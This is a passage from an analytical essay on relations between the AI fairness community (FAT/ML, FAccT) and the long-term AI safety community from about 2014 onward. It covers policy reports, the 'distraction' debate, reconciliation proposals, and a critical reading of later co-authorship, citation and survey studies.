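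People may also have chosen meetings that matched their existing interests. Many people on the Effective Altruism Forum cared about long-term safety, and a short notice there, *Upcoming workshops on future of AI*, singled out the Pittsburgh event as the one readers might find particularly relevant.

The report that followed, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), covers fairness and safety in one chapter but under separate headings. The council linked fairness to decisions about people and safety to the control of physical equipment. It traced the concern with justice and fairness to three of the workshops, but not to the one in Pittsburgh.

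This distinction is different from the one between present and future harm. Much of the Pittsburgh discussion was about what AI could learn from the engineers who make aircraft, bridges and power plants safe. Dario Amodei spoke there, and the council quoted at length the five problems he illustrated with a cleaning robot. In another chapter, the council discussed superintelligence and concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears are justified: deal with today's security, privacy and safety risks, and fund some longer-term research. It also thought machines were very unlikely to match people's broad intelligence within 20 years.

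The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on superintelligence for years, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), because the council had acknowledged the discussion and recommended funding for long-term research. The council was in effect dealing with three subjects: fairness, the engineering of safe machines, and superintelligence, though people who speak of two camps tend to treat the last two as one.

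The council also wrote that fairness and safety are "related" at a technical level, since in both cases engineers try to avoid unintended behaviour and to collect evidence that failures are unlikely. It applied ideas from each to the other. For example, its section on fairness included advice that Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, gave developers at the Pittsburgh workshop, which was to make a long list of bad outcomes and write tests for each. The council's example was a photo-captioning program that was accurate on most pictures but labelled some dark-skinned people as gorillas, an error that a test aimed at human faces might have caught.

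Another example, from FAT/ML co-founder Moritz Hardt, is hypothetical software that looks for false names on a website. Invented names are often unusual, so the software learns to flag any first name that occurs only once. Names from a small ethnic group are rare in the data because the group is small, so the software flags its members too often. This happens even though nobody intended it and the data represent the population correctly.

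Hardt's presence in the report is less surprising given that Ed Felten, who had spoken at the first FAT/ML workshop, co-chaired the subcommittee that developed it. The council's view that the two subjects are related may be partly due to him, and may not have been common in either community.

The second body is the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that several large technology companies founded in 2016. It organised its work in "thematic pillars", including one for safety-critical AI and another for fair, transparent and accountable AI. The second pillar had close ties to FAT*. The Partnership's *Join The Partnership at FAT\* 2020* (2020) announced a paper, a tutorial and an evening event at that year's conference. The paper drew on interviews with developers and found that techniques for explaining AI decisions did not yet provide the transparency people hoped for.

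The Partnership on AI's separate pillars for safety and fairness are weak evidence of a quarrel between the two fields, because an organisation with many subjects has to divide them somehow, and the same companies paid for both. But such divisions do affect who meets whom. A developer who joined the work on fairness would have got to know people from FAT*, and might never have come across the cleaning robot example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

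### Tone

Judging by the texts alone, the fairness researchers were more alarmed than the long-term safety researchers. Hardt and Barocas opened their abstract with "growing anxieties" about machine learning in commerce, employment, healthcare, education and policing. They quoted a government report on harm to people who were already disadvantaged. In 2018 FAT/ML's organisers wrote that policymakers, regulators and advocates had "expressed fears".

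The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is much more optimistic. Its signatories called the potential benefits "huge" and an end to disease and poverty "not unfathomable". The words "risk", "danger" and "superintelligence" do not appear in it, and its strongest negative term is "pitfalls".

This mild tone does not reliably show what people in Puerto Rico believed. FLI wanted signatures from researchers who build AI, and critics had called its agenda "anti-AI", a charge that Russell and colleagues firmly rejected. The programme of the private meeting was blunter, with a three-hour session on whether an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves, is science or fiction, and whether anyone could contain the result. Hardt and Barocas had a different audience, machine learning researchers,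 and needed to show them that discrimination was an urgent matter.

The examples also differ. Amodei and colleagues, who expected AI to be "overwhelmingly beneficial" and thought that talk of extreme scenarios often lacked precision, wrote about vases, sweet wrappers and an office pet that a robot washes with soap. These examples are clear, rather charming and unlikely to anger readers. FAT/ML's examples were people refused loans or marked as likely criminals, which made it harder to discuss the mathematics without also discussing who was to blame.

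FAT/ML's organisers mostly wrote in the present tense about systems in use, while the long-term half of the 2015 "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" is full of "if", "might" and "could". "Research Priorities" had no cases to cite, so it argues by analogy. Homeowners buy fire insurance although a fire is unlikely, and in the same way a small chance of very capable AI is enough to justify some research. It also cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The insurance argument is reasonable for the modest investment the paper requests. The Rutherford story shows only that experts can be wrong, and they can overestimate a technology as well as underestimate it.

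However, the two groups sounded alike when they addressed researchers directly. Both presented a harm as a problem that a machine learning researcher could start working on immediately. Hardt and Barocas asked, "How can we achieve high classification accuracy while eliminating discriminatory biases?" Amodei and colleagues asked how to ensure that a robot will not disturb its surroundings.

### Shared conferences

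They also looked for those researchers in the same places. The two safety papers cite work from workshops at ordinary AI conferences. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute both had papers in the 2015 workshops of AAAI, a large AI conference. Amodei and colleagues cited a paper from a 2016 ICML workshop on reliable machine learning and an invited talk from ICML 2015, the conference in Lille where FAT/ML held its second workshop.

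FAT/ML returned to ICML in Stockholm in July 2018. It is unclear whether a long-term safety workshop met there at the same time. Even if one did, that would be little evidence that the two groups mixed, because attendees had dozens of workshops to choose from and could spend the whole weekend in one room.

In these documents at least, law and policy connected the two communities more than technical research did. Calo, a lawyer, gave one of the opening talks in Puerto Rico and again at Asilomar, helped host the White House workshop in Seattle, and co-chaired a track at the first FAT* conference. Crawford, a social researcher, spoke in Seattle, as the Tech Policy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016) records, and then at Asilomar. Felten, the only computer scientist of the three, went from FAT/ML to a government job at the White House, where his subcommittee dealt with both subjects.

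## What participants said about the other camp

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who both spoke at FLI's meetings, also wrote the best-known complaints of these years about the attention given to long-term safety. Safety researchers wrote less about fairness work, and some of the harshest remarks came from people in neither camp.

### Crawford and Calo in 2016

Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* in the New York Times in June 2016, a month after ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. She wrote that warnings about superintelligent machines from Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and others had attracted millions of dollars and prompted many conferences. She dismissed these fears as "hand-wringing" and "a distraction from the very real problems" that AI was already causing. She meant sexism, racism and other discrimination in software used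 to sort people at work and in court.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who followed the dispute closely, quoted this passage in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018) and called it "representative" of a wider backlash. But he wanted a clear example of the dispute he was proposing to settle, and he did not count how many people agreed with Crawford.

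Crawford knew the fairness community from the inside. Her list of publications includes a paper for FAT/ML's 2016 workshop, written with Solon Barocas, Hanna Wallach and two others, on the ethics of AI systems that run experiments on their own. Its topic is close to "safe exploration", one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. So in the same year that she called the fear of superintelligence a distraction, she was working on a problem that also worried safety researchers.

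In October Crawford and Calo published *There is a blind spot in AI research* in Nature. According to the summary at the top, fears about the future were "distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems". The article itself is milder. Crawford and Calo described three common responses to the social effects of AI: complying with rules, designing with users' values in mind, and thought experiments, including those about superintelligence. They called all three valuable but insufficient. Their main complaint was that nobody had agreed on how to measure the effects over time of systems already used in hospitals and courts. Editors often write such summaries, but Calo cited the sentence in an article of his own a year later, so he evidently agreed with it.

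One of their examples shows what they wanted researchers to study. A program learned from hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would develop complications, and it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospital automatically sent those patients to intensive care. Few of them therefore appeared in the records as needing further care, and the program classified them as low risk. Finding this mistake requires knowing how the hospital works. The case would also have suited the safety researchers' agenda, because the program did what its designers had specified and still gave dangerous advice.

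Crawford and Calo called FAT/ML's upcoming New York workshop a promising sign and asked governments, foundations and companies to spend much more on this kind of work. Their article was partly an appeal to fund their own field. That helps explain why they presented the two concerns as rivals, though it doesn't make the article wrong.

### Two keynotes

In December 2017 Crawford gave a keynote on bias at NIPS, a machine learning conference in Long Beach that drew nearly 8,000 researchers, according to WIRED. She described two kinds of harm. Gizmodo quoted her definition of an "allocative harm", in which a system gives or withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a mortgage. A "representational harm", as Packt Hub summarised it, occurs when a system reinforces the subordination of a group, for example through stereotypes, even if it hands out nothing. Representational harms are harder to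 measure because they work slowly, through people's attitudes.

WIRED called Crawford's talk an "ethical wake-up call". She urged the researchers to look for ways to reduce the accidental or intentional harm their creations might do. Amodei and colleagues had made much the same request about accidents 18 months earlier. Crawford sounded more like a safety researcher when addressing people who could do the work than she had in the New York Times.

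Latanya Sweeney's opening keynote at the first FAT* conference, in February 2018, was titled "Saving Humanity". Its abstract in the conference programme ends with questions that FLI might also have asked: "Is humanity itself at risk and if so, how do we control our destiny?" But in her account the danger comes from technology designers, and humanity can lose control without any machine escaping from its makers. She described these designers as "the new policymakers", whom nobody elected and whose decisions can undo laws and protections that people took for granted.

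The organisers gave Sweeney the first slot, so they evidently did not think a question about humanity's future was out of place at a fairness conference. However, an abstract shows only what a speaker planned to discuss, and a dramatic title helps attract an audience.

### Critics who did not work on fairness

Many of those who dismissed long-term safety were ordinary AI researchers. Andrew Ng said in 2015 that he did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni reported in MIT Technology Review that when he asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, about two-thirds chose "more than 25 years". He treated this as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

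In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni's survey had never asked about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in that survey and was still worried. A survey by Bostrom had asked about the threat, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. Etzioni also apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. The exchange was one of the rudest of the period, and it concerned forecasts rather than discrimination.

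Baum suggested that such researchers were impatient because the field had been through cycles of hype and disappointment, and many in it thought talk of superintelligence put its respectability at risk. Safety researchers who heard the word "distraction" at conferences may often have heard it from engineers with no particular interest in fairness.

### What safety researchers said about fairness work

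Direct attacks by the long-term camp on the near-term camp are hard to find. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) write in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that some people in the long-term camp suggested their problems "dwarf any near-term concerns in importance". They cite two general books on advanced AI for this, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*.

Baum explained the reasoning. If all lives count equally, future lives count too, and there could be far more of them than there are people alive today. Here is an invented calculation of the kind he had in mind. A reform of risk scores would certainly help 1 million people. A safety project has only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction, but 10 trillion people might live in the future if humanity survives. The project's expected benefit is

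10 trillion × 1/1,000,000 = 10 million people,

so it appears ten times as valuable as the reform, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. The weak point is the one-in-a-million chance, which nobody can measure. If the true figure is one in a billion, the expected benefit falls to 10,000 people and the reform is a hundred times better.

Baum found it ironic that the same principle of equality can lead people both to oppose racial bias and to set it aside. He admitted that this way of thinking "can seem harsh". But he was describing an outlook, and he named nobody who had called racial bias trivial. His account is reasonable evidence that some safety researchers ranked fairness work low, but not that they campaigned against it. A fairness researcher might still find the ranking offensive.

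The fullest reply from a safety researcher was conciliatory. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, wrote that she often heard people in machine learning call superintelligence a distraction from "the *real* problem X", where X might be bias, unemployment or privacy. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) called people who care about current and future systems "natural allies". Her own field was the one being criticized, and her friendliness also helped defend it.

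### The distraction argument

Calo (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, gave the most careful version of the complaint. He called it an argument from opportunity cost, and quoted a warning from Barocas, one of FAT/ML's founders, about an "AI Policy Winter". It has three steps:

1. Attention, money and talent are scarce.
2. Talk of a distant catastrophe draws them away from present harms.
3. Present harms therefore get less than they otherwise would.

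These steps alone do not show that anyone has made a mistake. If the catastrophe is likely enough, it deserves the attention, and someone could equally call present harms the distraction. Calo recognized this and compared the rest of AI policy in that case to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, so he also had to argue that the threat is remote.

Calo argued that nothing in research at the time pointed towards a machine with general intelligence, and that there was no reason to expect such a machine to want power. The first argument has looked weaker since 2017. As for the second, safety researchers worried mostly about a machine that causes a disaster while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips. Calo doubted that a machine could be both primitive enough to have one arbitrary goal and advanced enough to outwit humanity. Bostrom's answer was that intelligence and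 goals are separate, so a machine could understand what people want and still make paperclips.

Calo had attended several events where "established computer scientists" took the danger seriously, and he cited FLI's as an example. Partly for that reason, he conceded that even a remote chance of catastrophe deserves some attention, but he disputed how much.

Krakovna denied that the two fields were dividing a fixed sum, describing their funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". This is a good answer about money over several years, but a weaker one about front-page space and senators' time, which do not grow.

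Krakovna considered whether concern about advanced AI diverted money, talent and media attention from present-day problems. She argued that donors such as Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project gave money because they cared about advanced AI, and would probably not have given it to fairness research instead. Baum added that for people with this outlook, AI competed with nuclear war and global warming. Krakovna also thought the safety field was still too small to have drained talent from any other, and that someone who cared mainly about social justice would choose to work on bias anyway. But she conceded the point about the media, writing that most articles about advanced AI had been alarmist and that she would be "very happy" if journalists dropped superintelligence and covered today's systems.

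Her points about money and talent describe early 2018, and she bases them on her own knowledge of the field, without figures. She also leaves out public money and policymakers' time, which were Calo's main concern. In 2016, at least, fears about superintelligence do not seem to have distracted American officials. Many speakers at the White House workshops put short-term concerns first, according to an FLI report that Baum quotes. The government's conclusion, published in the same week as the Nature article, was that these fears should hardly affect current policy.

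The best direct test of whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms came much later. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated various risks. The table shows how much the headlines about catastrophe changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

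| What people rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI can cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely the harms are (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How serious they would be (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the numbers would be negative. Only one is, and that result did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Hoes and Gilardi applied a stricter standard of proof because they tested dozens of hypotheses, and some would appear to succeed by chance. By that standard, only the +0.18 is clearly different from zero, and it is the opposite of what distraction would produce. Participants in the third experiment also thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they had read.

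This is fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make the public care less about bias or job losses. It does not settle Calo's question, because Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions, not budgets, and money a foundation spends on one problem is unavailable for another even if people worry about both. An experiment from 2024 also cannot show how years of coverage affected researchers and officials around 2016. The growth of the fairness field in those years does count against the argument, though the field might have grown faster without the competition.

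### Attempts at reconciliation

Baum (2016) called for peace between the two camps before the Nature article appeared. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 6 October, he proposed three kinds of action that would help with both present and future systems: persuading AI researchers to care about society, doing technical work to make AI safer, and improving policy. His example of the technical work was preventing unwanted side effects. Engineers may want a military drone to avoid killing civilians, and one day they may want a superintelligent stock trader to avoid attacking people.

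In his longer paper, Baum proposed a different division, between "societalists", who develop AI for the benefit of society, whether they care more about the present or the future, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake. He rewrote Crawford's passage to make scientific triumphalism the distraction and to include both discrimination and extinction among the neglected problems.

Baum advised advocates to stress near-term issues because it is easier to interest AI researchers in them. He hoped some of the people they persuaded would then accept the ethical argument for caring about the distant future. He described this as a win for both sides, but a fairness researcher could reasonably see it as a plan to use her subject to recruit people to long-term concerns.

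Another appeal came in January 2019 from Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge. The new journal Nature Machine Intelligence had invited their paper, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Ó hÉigeartaigh ran. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* called the supposed disconnect between the two sets of issues "a mistake". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that long-term researchers should take an interest in current problems because policies and collaborations set up now could affect what happens later. They also argued that people working on current problems could benefit from the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. The advice to long-term researchers is more convincing, because forecasts of superintelligence would have been little use to a defence lawyer whose client had a high COMPAS score.

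Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that "near-term" and "long-term" were themselves part of the trouble, because the words mix up four separate questions:

- Capabilities: is the subject today's systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: is it their immediate effects or those far in the future?
- Certainty: are the effects well understood or speculative?
- Extremity: does the researcher give priority to the very largest harms?

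Predictive policing, for instance, uses today's technology but could entrench an injustice for generations. The subject of Sweeney's keynote also combines existing technology with lasting effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone argued that a choice between two camps leaves such subjects neglected. Their scheme also separates disagreements that look alike. Etzioni and Bostrom, for example, disagreed about whether anyone could usefully work on superintelligence now, though their disagreement seemed to be about when it would arrive.

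All these proposals came from people at institutes concerned wholly or partly with long-term risks, and none had a fairness researcher as an author. The long-term camp had more to gain from a truce, since its members were the ones accused of wasting everyone's attention. There was still no truce by the end of the decade. In *Medium-term artificial intelligence and society*, Baum (2020) still called the divide "sometimes acrimonious".

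### People who worked in both settings

Published quarrels can give a misleading idea of how people behaved. About three months after the Nature article, Crawford and Calo were both at Asilomar, talking to people whose priorities they had criticised in print.

Some younger researchers combined the subjects. Roel Dobbe, Sarah Dean, Thomas Gilbert and Nitin Kohli wrote a paper for FAT/ML's last workshop, in Stockholm in 2018. Kohli had also helped give a tutorial at the first FAT* conference. By 2021 Gilbert was at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety centre that Russell founded, and he and Dean had written *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* with two others.

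In that paper Dean and colleagues advised readers not to take the names "safety" and "fair" too seriously, because both fields broadly agree that a good system has to be safe and fair. They located the difference in how researchers set up a problem, which makes the split look more like one of training than of values. A safety researcher tends to ask whether a system can learn what people want by watching them, and whether it stays suitably unsure about the answer. A fairness researcher starts from standards that institutions already use and tries to translate them into something a computer can check. For the fictional lender, the safety researcher might design software that infers borrowers' and managers' preferences from their behaviour, while the fairness researcher might begin with the four-fifths rule.

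Dobbe criticised the fairness community from within. In the abstract of an invited talk, he granted that fairness metrics help people diagnose and discuss problems, but objected to companies that sold "poorly validated tools" as a quick fix for bias. He later worked on safety with Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who had repeated the *Gender Shades* audit. Data & Society (2024) cites their analysis of deaths during public tests of self-driving cars to support its view that engineers cannot guarantee safety if they ignore the people around a machine. Dobbe and Raji also wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*.

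These are a handful of people, and most of their joint work on safety came after the workshops ended. Their examples show that people could move between the fields, but not how often they did.

### Statements from after 2019

The harshest and most quoted statements came later. In 2023 FLI published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. Sætra and a co-author listed some of the experts who attacked these texts, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Raji. A Nature editorial that year told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and *Big bang, low bar* is partly a reply to it.

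By then the distraction argument also included an accusation about motives. In 2016 Crawford and Calo had criticised their opponents' priorities without questioning their sincerity. An opinion piece in The Wire Science said that "doomsaying is great marketing" and suggested that talk of extinction helps to sell AI to companies afraid of being left behind. Under a similar article by Calo in the magazine Undark, a reader replied that the people giving these warnings might believe them.

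In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in the journal *First Monday* that the drive to build general AI comes from a family of ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. Gebru had presented *Gender Shades* at the first FAT* conference, but the article is an intellectual history, not a memoir of those years. She also wrote it after Google had tried to suppress her research and after the public fights of 2023. The article is good evidence of how deep the hostility had become by 2024. It can mislead readers about 2014–2018 because it makes the two communities look like moral opponents from the start, even though Whittaker, one of the critics of 2023, had been a guest at Asilomar in 2017.

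## Surveys, citation counts and co-authorship studies

Four later studies count papers, co-authors or survey answers. None compares the two camps in 2014–2017, when four of the five FAT/ML workshops took place, so they measure the separation in later years.

### What the fairness conference published

*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) examined all 224 papers and abstracts from the conference's first four meetings, held from 2018 to 2021. Two of the five authors labelled each one by topic, using several labels where needed. They started with fairness, transparency and accountability, and added "long-term impact" after testing the scheme on a fifth of the papers. Fairness applied to 69 percent of the papers, transparency and accountability to 26 percent each, and long-term impact to 17 percent.

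The label behind the last figure, about 38 papers, covered strategic behaviour, sequences of decisions, feedback loops, polarisation, and trust and disinformation, which was the most common of these. These are effects that existing systems build up over time, so the figure doesn't necessarily indicate much interest in long-term safety. The urn model of predictive policing, for example, would fit under feedback loops. The scheme had no label for loss of control over advanced AI, so a paper on that subject would probably have ended up under "other".

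Laufer and colleagues also mapped citations to and from the papers of 2018–2020, and used an algorithm to find clusters of papers that cite one another heavily. The ten largest clusters included ones on fairness in machine learning, explainability, privacy and recommender systems, but none on the safety of advanced AI. The researchers named the clusters after common words in the titles, so a larger cluster could include a few safety papers without its name showing it.

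Laufer and colleagues then emailed a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 replied. Thirty-six of them answered a question about which values the conference should address beyond the three in its name, and they proposed 19, including safety, loyalty and sustainability. The paper doesn't report how many people proposed safety or what they meant by it, which could have been anything from the safety of self-driving cars to the risks of superintelligence. The response rate was 6.5 percent, so the survey is weak evidence of what members wanted.

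The answers are more useful on disagreements within FAccT. Respondents described a divide between technical researchers, social scientists and activists, and one had heard people speak "with true disdain towards engineers". Some of the later hostility towards safety researchers may therefore have come from an existing argument among fairness researchers about engineers.

### Who writes with whom

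In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including NeurIPS, ICML and FAccT. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, which left 6,442.

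Roytburg and Miller classified a paper as safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, as ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and otherwise as mixed. They labelled authors the same way, using the keywords from all their papers. For the author network, they dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 people.

Their main result is a homophily of 83.1 percent, meaning that this share of co-authorship ties joins researchers in the same camp. In an invented network of six researchers, three work on safety and three on ethics. Each has written with both of the others in their camp, and one safety researcher has also written with one ethics researcher. Six of the seven ties are within a camp, so homophily is 86 percent.

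The figure for each camp is lower than the overall figure because the tie between Cat and Xi counts as a cross-camp tie for each camp but only once in the total. Four ties involve a safety researcher, and three of them (75 percent) stay inside the camp. In the real network, the figures were 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics.

If the six labels were assigned at random and the ties stayed the same, an average of 40 percent of ties would join people with the same label, because each person shares a label with only two of the other five. The actual figure is 86 percent, so the six researchers are clearly more divided than chance would predict. In a large network with two camps of similar size, chance would give about 50 percent.

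The other important measure is the share of shortest paths between the camps that pass through a given researcher. Any path from Ann to Zoe through co-authors, for example, includes Cat and Xi. Cat is on all nine of the shortest paths between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, counting those that begin with her. If the labels were random, she would still be on 73 percent of such paths on average, because she connects the two halves of the network whatever anyone works on. Only the remaining 27 percentage points have anything to do with safety and ethics.

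Roytburg and Miller made the same comparison. The table shows how many of the shortest paths between the camps run through the authors with the most co-authors.

| | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Top 5%, after removing the 100 best-connected people | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| Top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected people | 50.8% | 47.5% |

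They interpret the 58 percent as a sign that contact between the camps depends on a small elite. But the top 1 percent would carry 52.9 percent of the paths even if the labels were meaningless. The extra five points are statistically significant but small, so most of this concentration arises because a few people in the network have very many co-authors.

They also warn that the connection is "extremely fragile" and decays much faster than in the random comparisons when the best-connected authors are removed. But in their own results, removing 200 people lowers the share of the top 5 percent by 37 points with the real labels and 39 with shuffled ones.

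The figures on distance are better evidence of a gap. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher are connected, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are shuffled. But only 15 percent of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five steps, so ethics researchers are, on average, slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. At seven steps, the difference between pairs within a group and pairs across groups is no longer significant.

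### How the labels affect the result

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 percent as collaborations between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. Yet 51 percent of the authors in their network are mixed, and only 1,233 are purely safety researchers and 1,003 purely ethics researchers. If half of the regular authors have used terms from both lists, the camps are less closed than the 83.1 percent figure suggests.

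The published percentages show that mixed authors cannot have formed a third group in the calculation. For every tie between the two camps, 73.5 percent implies 2.77 ties within safety, and 68.2 percent implies 2.14 within ethics. Ties within the camps therefore make up 4.91 of every 5.91, or 83.1 percent, which leaves no ties for a third group.

Roytburg and Miller also cannot have simply left out the mixed authors. A purely safety author and a purely ethics author can never share a paper in this collection, because any keyword in the paper would make at least one of them mixed. Without mixed authors, homophily would therefore be 100 percent by definition. Roytburg and Miller must have assigned mixed authors to one camp or the other, but they don't explain how.

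Co-authors get part of their labels from the papers they wrote together. Suppose Xi has written one paper on fairness and then writes two with Cat, a safety researcher, on interpretability, which is on the study's list of safety keywords. If each paper matches one keyword, two-thirds of Xi's matches are now for safety. If the study assigned people to the camp they matched most often, it would label Xi a safety researcher and count her work with Cat as collaboration within the safety camp. The count would therefore miss more of Xi's collaboration across the two camps as she did more of it.

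Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because it also breaks the link between a label and the shared papers behind it. A fairer test would label each author in a pair using only papers written without the other. Homophily would probably still be above chance, but the size of the effect can't be determined from the published figures.

The keyword lists are also a problem because they put "interpretability" and "explainability" under safety and "transparency" under ethics, although FAT/ML's organisers had been asking for interpretable models since 2014. Rich Caruana's Halifax talk against black-box models would probably have counted as safety research.

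Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on 225 papers they had sorted by hand. The keywords found 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but also let through many unrelated ones. To filter these out, Roytburg and Miller added the language model, which agreed with two human checkers on 91 and 94 percent of 120 decisions about whether a paper belonged in the collection. Those decisions don't show whether the keywords correctly classed a paper as safety or ethics.

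### What each camp writes about the other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how papers in AI ethics and AI safety treat the other field. The revised version of their study covers 3,555 papers, about half from each field. The ethics papers come from the proceedings of FAccT and of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society that also began in 2018. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety, so they collected the safety papers from an earlier review, the publications of 35 organisations and the work of some individual researchers.

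A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement is how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions. Integration is how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high and scores of 1 and 2 as low, so the papers fall into four groups according to whether they score high or low on each measure.

| Group | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
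|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96% | 95% |
| Coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4 percent of papers across both fields as disengaged. They define disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to deal with the disagreements, but their scores do not measure refusal. A paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest mark for engagement, even if it covers a topic that interests both. An audit of face-analysis software, for example, has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence. The study also does not show how often papers discuss any neighbouring field, such as economics or computer security, which readers would need to know to interpret the 95.4 percent.

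The counts of confrontational papers, 26 in ethics and 6 in safety, are more informative. They agree with the published statements, in which the complaint about distraction came mostly from the ethics side. However, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts, and safety researchers do much of their arguing on sites like LessWrong, so the count may miss some of their harsher remarks.

The researchers also scored 272 papers themselves, to check the model. These were all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare groups and 100 random ones from the disengaged group. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two scorers agree only as often as luck would produce and 1 if they always agree. For example, if they agree on 80 percent of papers and luck would give 60 percent, kappa is

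(0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

Agreement between the researchers and the model was modest at first, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, although the sample contained many difficult cases. Where their scores differed from the model's, the researchers then read its explanations and changed their own scores if they found the explanations persuasive. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62. The initial values are the better guide because the revised scores are not an independent check on the model.

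A sample of 100 is also too small to find many papers that the model wrongly called disengaged. If 2 percent of the papers it called disengaged were misclassified, it missed about 67, and the three rare groups together would grow from 163 papers to 230. The sample would contain only two of the missed papers on average. No plausible error would overturn the finding that most papers ignore the other field, but comparisons between groups of a few dozen papers are less reliable.

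Sorting papers by venue also produces some odd results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's 2025 paper on the philosophy of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, counts as ethics because they presented it at AIES, although its subject belongs to safety by Roytburg and Miller's keywords. Work from Google or Meta on coping with noisy data counts as safety research, though the researchers may not see themselves as part of any camp.

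Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found signs that safety and ethics papers have become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. They used software to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. They warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound the same. If the trend is real, the two fields' subjects are growing closer while their authors remain mostly separate.

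### Which methods researchers trust

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers instead of sorting their papers, and interviewed 17 of them. Most were recruited through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Asked to choose their main area, 32 chose technical work, 26 sociotechnical work, 25 governance and 10 normative work such as philosophy. Seventy-seven identified with more than one area, which is another reason to be careful with studies that assign each person to only one.

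The survey described four risks: programmers losing their skills, smaller languages dying out, human extinction, and biased decisions in courts, medicine and hiring. For each risk, participants rated four methods, two that involved studying people and two that did not. For biased decisions, one method was to test whether a more transparent system helps a judge to be fair, and another was to run the system on a standard set of test questions.

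For a serious risk that is already present, sociotechnical researchers rated methods that study people 0.74 points higher than other methods on a five-point scale. Technical researchers also favoured methods that study people, but by 0.42 points. For a serious but distant risk such as extinction, the same statistical model gives a preference of 0.41 points among sociotechnical researchers and 0.09 among technical researchers.

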